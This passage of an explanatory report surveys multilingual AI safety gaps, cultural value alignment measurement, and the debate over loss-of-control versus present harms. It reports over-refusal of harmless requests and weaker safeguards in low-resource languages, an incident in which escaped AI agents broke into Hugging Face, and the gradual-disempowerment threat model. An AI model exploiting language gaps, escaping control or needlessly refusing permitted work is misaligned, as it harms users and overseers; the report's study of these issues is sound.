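| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.20 | 98% |

Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, has about as large a gap in Chinese as in English. This is further evidence that the developer's choice of training languages matters more than any special property of English. But the gap is as much a symptom as a cause, because a small gap in Bengali just means that the model gives safe answers only slightly more probability than unsafe ones. The gap also doesn't exactly predict how often the model answers safely. Qwen's gap is larger in Swahili than in Bengali, but its Swahili answers are less safe.

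Some of the transfer may happen because models work partly in English even when they write in another language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined four open models as they wrote French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The study decoded the models' internal states, layer by layer, into the word each state most resembled. As Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before their French equivalents. Across the four languages, about 55% of Llama's words passed through English, mostly nouns and verbs. In Aya, which has more varied training data, the figure for Mandarin was 41%.

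Schut and colleagues did not study refusals, but if a model recognises danger in the same English-like form, English safety training should work whenever the model can convert a request into that form. The training would then work well in French and badly in Khmer, which is roughly what the tests found. Lemofouet and colleagues describe supporting research, which found that refusals in different languages share an underlying structure. This idea would not explain why Grok is safer in Bengali than in English.

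Some of the failures may come from faulty translations in the tests. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of MultiJail's translations, and the speakers found notable faults in 11%. In one, a phrase about starting a car without its key had become "warm a car". Bad translations account for some of the strangest results, but across the whole dataset translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

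The prompts with the largest τ were more often about physical matters such as theft and weapons than about abstract ones such as discrimination. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some of these 12 mentioned American institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the second language. Tests based on local life, such as the Taiwan benchmark, avoid this problem, but their results are harder to compare with English ones.

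Machine translation brings a further risk, because the translating model may refuse to translate a prompt. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages. In two of the sets, 978 of 6,820 translations failed and needed repair. A team that silently dropped such failures could lose the most dangerous prompts and make a language look safer than it is. After automatic checks, 1.2% of the audited items were still in English.

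### What safety training costs users

Safety training can also make a model less useful, and how much may differ by language. In tests by Al Sahili and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. A developer who checked only for harmful answers would miss Qwen's problem.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss directly. They compared four open models with versions of the same models that had most of their safety training removed. Both versions answered 300 questions per language that sound dangerous but are harmless, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer. The loss in each language is the share of comparisons won by the version with less safety training. A model may write poor Thai even without safety training, so scoring only the safety-trained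 version would mix the effect of that training with the model's weakness in Thai.

Safety training reduced the helpfulness of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. For Llama 3.3 the differences were smaller. Safety training also gave less protection in many of these languages than in English. On the questions closest to the borderline, most of the loss in helpfulness came from refusals. On the others, both versions usually answered, but the safety-trained one tended to leave out practical steps or useful detail, which a count of refusals would miss.

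Qwen 3 showed the opposite pattern. Its safety cost was 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese, 47.0% in Vietnamese, 45.0% in Thai and 44.1% in Arabic. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower figures to safeguards that often failed to activate outside English, so users in those languages kept more useful answers but had less protection.

The team then ran a better-controlled experiment. It trained two copies of a small Qwen model identically, except that one got 20,000 English safety examples and the other got 20,000 ordinary ones. English again had the highest cost, at 57.9%, compared with an average of 41.6% across four other languages. This supports the team's account of Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 was an exception to the main finding that other languages usually have a higher cost than English. That finding therefore still depends on the first comparison, in which removing the safety training may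 have changed the models in other ways. The team did check that the removal affected ordinary tasks about equally in each language.

### Which remedies help

The obvious remedy is to add safety examples in the languages concerned. In the European experiment, this cut harmful answers in the large model from 9.1% to 0.8% in the languages with less text. But good examples are scarce in many languages, and *MPO* describes a way to manage with poor ones. Standard training learns directly from translated pairs of safe and unsafe answers, including their mistakes. MPO instead takes the model's own reward gap in English as a target and penalises the squared difference between it and each other language's gap. The gap is 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.04 in Bengali, so Bengali gets a stronger push than Arabic. A second penalty keeps the model's representations of English text close to the original.

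Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with both methods on the same 700 pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. These are the rates of unsafe answers on MultiJail:

| Language | Before | Direct Preference Optimization | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
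| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| Average | 31.9% | 14.7% | 6.0% |

The standard method hardly changed the rate in Swahili, while MPO cut it by more than two-thirds. With Gemma 2, which was safer to begin with, MPO lowered the average only from 11.0% to 6.8%. General knowledge scores barely changed, but some of MPO's gain may come from needless refusals, as with the Singlish model. General knowledge tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so checking this would require a test like Yoon's.

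The quality of data can matter more than the quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, researchers trained open models to imitate a stronger model's refusals. When they left the stronger model's ambiguous answers in the training data, the success rate of harmful requests rose by up to 16.6 percentage points.

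Developers can also add a separate filter without changing the main model. SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages trained on both local and translated prompts, blocked harmful requests 48% more successfully than Meta's general-purpose filter. For most low-resource languages, translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than checking the original. Translation is cheap and makes direct use of English safety training, but a filter that checks only the English version may miss an insult or a scam that depends on local wording.

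Krasnodębska and colleagues found something similar for ordinary answers. With the small Llama model, translating the request into English and the reply back gave more fluent and correct text in low-resource languages than letting the model answer directly. Translation gave no such benefit with the large model. These gains come from different tests and starting points, so they don't show which remedy is best.

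### Current models

Zhang and colleagues published the most recent comparison of several companies' models across languages in May 2026. Averaged over ten languages, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude models, 2.9% to 3.0% for DeepSeek, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini and 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok. Many of these models were small or already old, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current systems.

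Newer models were not reliably safer. Among the Claude models, a version of Claude 3 Haiku did best and a version of the later Haiku 4.5 did worst. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better than the newer Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-4.1 mini did better than the older GPT-4o mini.

Developers report better results for their latest systems. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. These claims are about overall rates, which can hide worse results in some languages.

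## Whose values do models express, and can that be measured?

People disagree about whether sex before marriage is wrong and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants. Developers therefore can't check a model's answers to such questions against one agreed standard, as they can when testing whether it refuses bomb-making requests in Czech or Hausa. Instead, researchers usually give the model an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country. Most models' answers are closest to those of people in rich Western countries. But the similarity scores are less precise than they look, and a closer match with a country isn't always better.

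### Comparing answers with GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions called GlobalOpinionQA. Most come from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, and 353 come from the World Values Survey. For each question, the team, from Anthropic, recorded the probability that a model gave to each option (P) and the share of a country's respondents who chose it (Q). The similarity between the two is 1 − D, where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

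D = √( ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M) )

M is the average of P and Q. KL(P, M), the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over all the options, measures how far P diverges from M. With base 2 logarithms, D ranges from 0 if the two sets of answers are identical to 1 if they share no options.

One survey question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone else chose democracy. For the United States, M is then 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The divergence from M is 0.267 for the model and 0.145 for Americans. The average of the two is 0.206, and its square root is 0.45, so the model's similarity to Americans is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The same steps give 0.49 for Turks and 0.22 for Russians. A country's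 final score is the average over all the questions.

The model's answers are closest to those of Americans, but not very close. By the same formula, the similarity between Americans and Turks is 0.94, and even Americans and Russians score 0.63, which is higher than the score for Americans and the model. People in all three countries were divided on this question, while the model put nearly all its probability on one answer. Durmus and colleagues saw the same overconfidence on other questions. A ranking of countries hides this because some country always comes first, even if none is close to the model.

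Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Anthropic had trained this early model mostly on English text, with feedback mainly from North Americans.

### Distances on the cultural map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used only ten survey questions, on subjects such as trust, abortion, national pride and the importance of God. Political scientists already use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models these questions in English, placed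 their answers on the map, and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each of 107 countries and territories.

GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's and farthest from Jordan's. The team then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. The table shows GPT-4o's distance from the real survey answers before and after this instruction.

| Country | No country named | Country named |
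|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming a country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's values for 71% of countries. It made the match much worse for Finland and Switzerland, where the answers had been nearly right without it, so the instruction is not a safe default for every user.

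All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed on tradition. GPT-4o was fairly secular, GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional, and two others were near the world average. Some later accounts omit these differences. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes all five as secular.

### Newer models, including Chinese ones

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models. Ten of them answered enough questions to get a position, and all ten were on the self-expression side. These are some of the positions, where higher numbers mean more self-expression and more secular values:

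| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |

In this study, a developer's nationality predicts little about how far apart two models are. GPT-4o is about 0.5 units from the Chinese model Yi and 3 units from its own smaller version. The two Qwen models in the table come from the same company and differ mainly in size, yet they are almost 5 units apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest model in the study, and most of the others are small or old.

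The models' positions also shift with the wording of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and tone alone moved Mistral by up to 2.4 units, which is as large as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao's study. When they reworded the instructions, Claude changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 cases, though usually by a point or two on a ten-point scale.

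To judge whether such noise matters, they calculated a ratio for every model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between reruns + variation between wordings) / variation between models

If rerunning a prompt typically moves a model's answer by 0.3 points, rewording it moves the answer by 0.9, and the models' average answers differ by 1.0, the ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

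The ratio's denominator is the variation between models, not between countries, so it is easy to read too much into this result. If every model rated homosexuality at 9 or 10, the models would hardly differ and the ratio could be high, yet all of them would still be far from a country whose people average 2. The 42% is therefore good evidence against ranking one model as more Western than another, but much weaker evidence against the Western lean they all share.

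Refusals are a separate difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any wording, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, would not answer the one on national pride. These questions are among the best at distinguishing cultures, so a model with stricter safety training may be harder to place on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked everything in English, so their results don't show where Qwen would land if asked in Chinese.

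### People disagree within countries as well as between them

Surveys like these record what people believe, which may differ from what they want a chatbot to tell them. Three large projects have asked people about AI directly.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The team asked them to discuss personal values and controversial subjects as well as ordinary ones. All the participants spoke English, and they were more likely than people worldwide to be white, Western and educated.

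Participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed on whether a model should reflect their own values, giving widely spread ratings that averaged 54. Participants with similar backgrounds also disagreed about specific answers. The same questions often came from people with different backgrounds. In one case, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists.

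Preferences varied somewhat by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings of the leading models. The best model for the American sample would win 45% of the time against three others chosen at random, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half.

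Meta's researchers ran a larger survey before they collected the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It covered 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four answers to each. Answers to a request for help after a loss, for example, might draw on faith or be secular. Most of the answer sets varied along the same two axes as the cultural map.

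People's values varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. Most people in each country were near the middle, with substantial numbers towards every corner. The 21 models the team tested were much more alike. In English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, and only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range. The rest had preferences that were more traditional, or more focused on security, than any model's answers.

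The true spread among people is probably a little narrower than the measured one. Each person's position on an axis depends on roughly seven choices, so chance alone would spread people out somewhat, whereas each model's position averages many more answers. The choice of requests, rather than chance, might explain why countries were so similar, because wedding toasts and travel tips leave less room for national differences than abortion does. Also, none of the five countries is in Africa or East Asia.

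The dataset that followed has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so a developer can see how much they disagreed before averaging their choices. In the older PRISM data, only one person judged each request.

Global Dialogues, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, covers more countries but asks about AI in general. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* pools seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Respondents agreed most about children: 80.7% considered AI a valuable educational tool, and 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. They were more divided about adults. Some 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% accepted AI as a romantic partner. More respondents trusted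 chatbots (55%) than trusted the companies that make them (about 34%).

These pooled figures show little about differences between countries. The Collective Intelligence Project reports about 1,000 participants in a single round, which is roughly 14 per country. An average over 14 Kenyans could easily differ from the national figure by 25 percentage points.

### Three tests of the measurements

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the strongest challenge to cultural scores. They tested whether the scores are stable, whether they extend to other questions, and whether a prompt can steer a model towards a culture, using five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

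One test of whether models' answers are stable used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of the 15 countries in the data typically differed by 0.114. The change of format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

They also tested models indirectly by having them choose between two versions of a job applicant's cover letter, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. When a model had to explain its reasoning before giving a rating, its preference between long-term and short-term outlooks shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. But attitudes to hierarchy barely moved under most of the changes, so some cultural scores may be more trustworthy than others.

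To test whether scores on some questions carry over to others, the team used six cultural dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They had the models answer a survey as people from 65 countries and grouped the countries by the models' answers on all six dimensions. Then they regrouped the countries using fewer dimensions and checked whether the groups stayed the same. The match was close to random with one or two dimensions but good with most of them. Real survey answers from the same countries showed the same pattern. A model that matches Japan on respect for authority may not match it on saving money, but the same is true of another country. This is a reason to ask both models and people many questions.

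In the steering test, models answered the GlobalOpinionQA questions as if they were people from each of the 15 countries. With an ordinary instruction, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between one country's answers and another's. With a prompt that software had optimised on real survey answers, the gap was 1.94 times as large. Under either prompt, then, another country's answers were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than the models' answers were.

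Part of that distance probably comes from the method. A country's answer is an average over many people, so it tends to fall near the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option. If Nigerians split evenly between two neighbouring options, their average lies halfway between the two, and a model that picks either option won't match it. This could also help reconcile the result with Tao's, since positions on the cultural map combine several questions and wordings. Both studies still found a considerable gap after steering.

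Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. In the original study, the model had to choose which lives to save. When Khan's team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. This shows that a claim about a model's values should specify which options the model had. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, because a system that allocates scarce ambulances may have to choose. Khan and colleagues still see some value in cultural evaluations, but they recommend that researchers publish their methods before running a test so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result.

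### Prompt language, nationality and values

A user's language does not reliably indicate their nationality, and neither determines what they believe. Many Indians write to chatbots in English, and Spanish speakers live in some 20 countries. A company that wants its model to suit Indians would therefore confuse the language of the prompt, the nationality of the user and the values in the answer if it translated its tests into Hindi and checked whether the answers matched Indian surveys.

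Prompting a model in another language often fails to produce the opinions common among that language's speakers. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the answers stayed closer to American and European views. One question asked whether the government should be able to stop calls for violent protests. Asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, the model answered that the government should have that power, as did 57% of Turkish respondents. Asked in Turkish for its own answer, it defended free speech. The two prompts measured different things, since only the English one asked the model to predict Turkish opinion.

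In other studies, language made more difference. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models usually matched the values of a country's people better when asked in the country's own language, with some exceptions, but their answers for different countries were still much too similar. In Meta's study, some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. Indians' preferences in the same study were about as varied as everyone else's, so this shift may not be an improvement. The models may have learned a stereotype of people who write in Hindi.

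Legal questions show why nationality needs separate treatment. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) put 500 questions to five models, including GPT-5 and China's Qwen3, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. For some questions, such as "Can I own a gun?", a good answer depends on the country. Qwen3 tended to assume the user was in China and answer only under Chinese law. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia could get a confident answer about the wrong legal system, even if the model reflected Chinese values well.

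Gemini 2.5 Pro graded five models' answers to moral questions, and all five models scored at least 4.4 out of 5. It graded the quality of their reasoning, not which side they took, and there were no human answers to compare with, so the scores are little evidence of whose morals the models followed. On a sample of the same answers, GPT-5's scores were on average 0.6 points higher than Gemini's, and Qwen's were 0.5 points lower.

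A developer can separate the three by asking each question in English and in Hindi, with and without telling the model that the user lives in India. If the answer to a legal question changes with the language but not with the stated country, the model is inferring location from language. To judge the values in the answers, the developer also needs to know what people in India prefer and how much they disagree.

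### What a developer can conclude from a low match

A model's survey answers may score low on similarity to Jordanians' answers because its training text and raters came from elsewhere. The low score may also come from refusals, the order of the options, or the model giving one confident answer to a question that divides Jordanians. The developer should repeat the survey in both Arabic and English, with several wordings, reversed options and a neutral choice. If the gap persists, the model's survey answers really do differ from those of Jordanians.

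A model's score on a values survey doesn't show how it responds to a Jordanian who asks for help with a family quarrel. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that survey answers predict behaviour in ordinary conversations, and Meta's researchers cite evidence that the two often differ. A more direct test is to have Jordanians read the model's replies to everyday requests and say which they prefer.

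A high match with a country's opinions can be undesirable. One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women, and a model that screens job applications should not take its answer from the majority in any country. About 31% of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. To get a perfect similarity score with Russia on this question, a model would have to tell a random 31% of the people who ask that it is unacceptable. Anthropic's model mostly answered that it depends on the situation, which may be more useful to someone who wants advice, even if it lowers the score. Durmus and colleagues take no position on how closely a model should match any population.

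Whether a model's answers should match a country's survey results depends on the task. If a journalist asks what Jordanians think about divorce, the answer should agree with the surveys, and a low match is an error. If a Jordanian asks for help with an email, the text should express that person's views. Tao and colleagues worry that a model's leanings could slip into people's messages and misrepresent them to the people they work with. Matching the national average wouldn't solve that problem, because Meta's survey found so much disagreement within countries. Training on the average would also favour the majority, as a pooled reward model does.

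PRISM suggests that users would dislike a model that takes no side when they ask for moral advice, though a developer might prefer one. Its participants gave lower ratings to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower ratings to refusals. A model could instead explain the main positions and ask what matters to the user, but none of these surveys measures how well models do that.

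## Which failures should come first: loss of control or harm from systems in use?

Two speakers at Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* took opposing views on which AI failures deserve the most work. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania, said that the AI safety movement focuses on undefined futures while ignoring damage that AI already does, such as data centres' heavy use of scarce water and power. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted more focus on what future models will make possible. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already have hundreds of thousands of operators, and better AI could help them clone voices and automate phishing. Kraprayoon expects that many Southeast Asian countries won't be able to afford the tools to defend themselves.

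Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the phrase "deferred justice" to sum up the complaint that money, talent and attention go to disasters that may never happen while marginalised people wait for help with harm they already suffer. The argument for putting loss of control first is that it could affect everyone, perhaps permanently, and that poorer countries would have the least protection. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* adds that the region's health and biological databases are poorly protected, and that a cyberattack on them could, at worst, help someone cause a biological catastrophe.

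Some scholars in the Global South reject the catastrophe argument itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), written at the University of Tunis, challenges the reasoning that leads from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. El Louadi finished the paper eight months before escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that threatened nobody's survival but makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation. Others accept the danger but consider it distant, as CAICT did when it ranked loss of control "medium-low".

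### Does talk of catastrophe displace work on present harm?

Warnings of catastrophe could displace work on present harm by changing what the public worries about, what researchers study, what funders pay for or what governments regulate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into causal steps and gives reasons to doubt several of them, including critics' view that the warnings increase hype and investment in AI. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harm.

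The best evidence concerns public worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings of present harms such as bias and misinformation.

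| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find the fall again when they repeated the measurement. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the repeat, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. However, the repeat included only Americans, while half the participants in the study that found the fall were British.

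All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, so the results may not apply in Kenya or Brazil. The experiments also tested just five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle whether existential-risk stories affect funding or regulators' attention.

Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention enough to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, report that such warnings have not led to lasting public action. People grow more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

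Counts of research papers give little support to the displacement claim either. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as safety, 2,959 as ethics (which includes bias, fairness and accountability) and 609 as a mixture. Safety papers therefore did not outnumber ethics papers at these conferences, although nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the safety research. The sample leaves out journals and company reports.

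Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, which makes the field look more divided than it is. The figure matches their separate percentages for safety and ethics researchers only if it excludes authors who have published on both subjects, who make up 51% of the network. Safety and ethics specialists seldom write together, but about half of the authors with two or more papers are not specialists.

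The funding figures here are rough. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, put the average budget of a government AI safety institute at $10 million. They estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, mostly through about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions requires an independent evaluation of the systems it pays for. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than 0.5%, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

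An audit in Brazil therefore seems to compete for funding mainly with new AI systems, and much less with research on loss of control. The comparison leaves out what AI companies and private donors spend on catastrophic risk, so philanthropists who fund one cause may still be giving less to the other.

The claim has more support for governments. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new safety institutes were designed to study frontier models and have no tools for monitoring systems already in use. This overstates the gap in Asia, where Singapore has tested models for cultural stereotypes and India's programme funds work on fraud. But neither project involves inspecting the software that welfare offices use to decide who gets help.

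Latin American lawmakers have put harm from deployed systems first. According to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, the region's AI bills follow the European Union's approach to such harm, and none has a provision on loss of control. Attention to present harm may have crowded out concern about catastrophe in those parliaments.

### What the few audits found

Latin American lawmakers may be thinking of harm from deployed systems, but few people have measured it. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the region's public sector. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By contrast, a government study counted 524 firms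 selling AI assurance in Britain in 2024.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a stake in this finding because they published it through the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial arm sells audits. Much of their evidence also comes from Eticas' own work, and they may have missed reports that agencies published only in local languages. But even twice as many audits as they found would cover only a small fraction of the systems in use.

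Their own evaluations found four recurring failures. Developers choose a target because it is easy to predict, advertise a misleading measure of accuracy, apply a model to people missing from its training data, or remove an attribute such as ethnicity and assume this removes the bias. A national child-welfare system in southern South America had all four problems. It combines government records on 3.9 million children, scores their risk every month and recommends that local offices review the 5% with the highest scores.

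Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers chose this target because the model predicted it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, sometimes because no agency hears of them. The model learns to find children who resemble past cases, so it may overlook those the state has always missed.

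The system's advertised accuracy of 0.94 is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who enters the programme than to one who doesn't. A caseworker can't tell from this number how many children the alerts miss. About 3 in every 1,000 children enter the programme, which would be 11,700 of the 3.9 million. If the system ran nationwide, it would flag 195,000 children. At the audit's detection rate of 73%, it would catch about 8,500 of the 11,700 and miss about 3,200. About 96% of the flagged children would never enter the programme.

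The rarity of separation does not by itself inflate the 0.94, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it does. Rarity matters because it makes most alerts false. How much harm a false alert does depends on what it leads to, such as an offer of help or an investigation.

The system scored children aged 16 and 17 and children without information about their parents, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing. It also gave Indigenous children a predicted risk about 28% higher than other children, although the developers had deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model. The underlying rates might differ between the groups, so this doesn't prove unfairness, but leaving out Indigenous status made the difference harder to monitor.

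Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone fixed the system. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas' audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will get worse. That audit found that Robot Laura was especially likely to miss the risk to women aged 18 to 39, and hospitals could then act on the finding.

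### Why ambitious use raises exposure

The audits mostly cover systems built to score or classify people, but general-purpose chatbots now do some professional work. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, journalism and education. Those in the Global South tended to use models for more complex and valuable tasks, while those in richer regions were more cautious. Where institutions are short of staff, models have started to fill in for lawyers, teachers and journalists.

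This shortage raises people's exposure to the model's mistakes because, as in an understaffed clinic, there may be nobody to catch them. A lawyer who asks a model to draft a claim can correct it, but someone who has never had a lawyer may file it as it stands. The shortage also makes the model more useful, since a chatbot that is usually right may be a large improvement for someone who would otherwise get no advice. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how often the model is wrong and what people would do without it.

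Popken and Raman spoke to about two people per country, so the interviews show how some professionals use models but not how common each use is. Some examples also don't fit the explanation that institutions are weak. Singapore uses a chatbot to help people in its small claims tribunals, but the country is rich and lawyers take no part in those tribunals. Mexico fits better, since some schools there have one computer for the whole building and some teachers have had no guidance on using language models. None of the AI companies Popken and Raman interviewed said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

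### Gradual disempowerment and dependency theory

A chatbot that replaces a missing teacher may help pupils this year but also weaken the case for training teachers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such changes could add up to a loss of control even if no AI system rebels. Several researchers have proposed this idea as a way to connect present harm with catastrophe.

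Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need people's work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to educate them and keep them fairly content. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, many governments could end up in a similar position.

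Competition would push in that direction, because firms and states that kept people in charge would lose to those that did not. Remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on a state that no longer needed them. People might stay comfortable but lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

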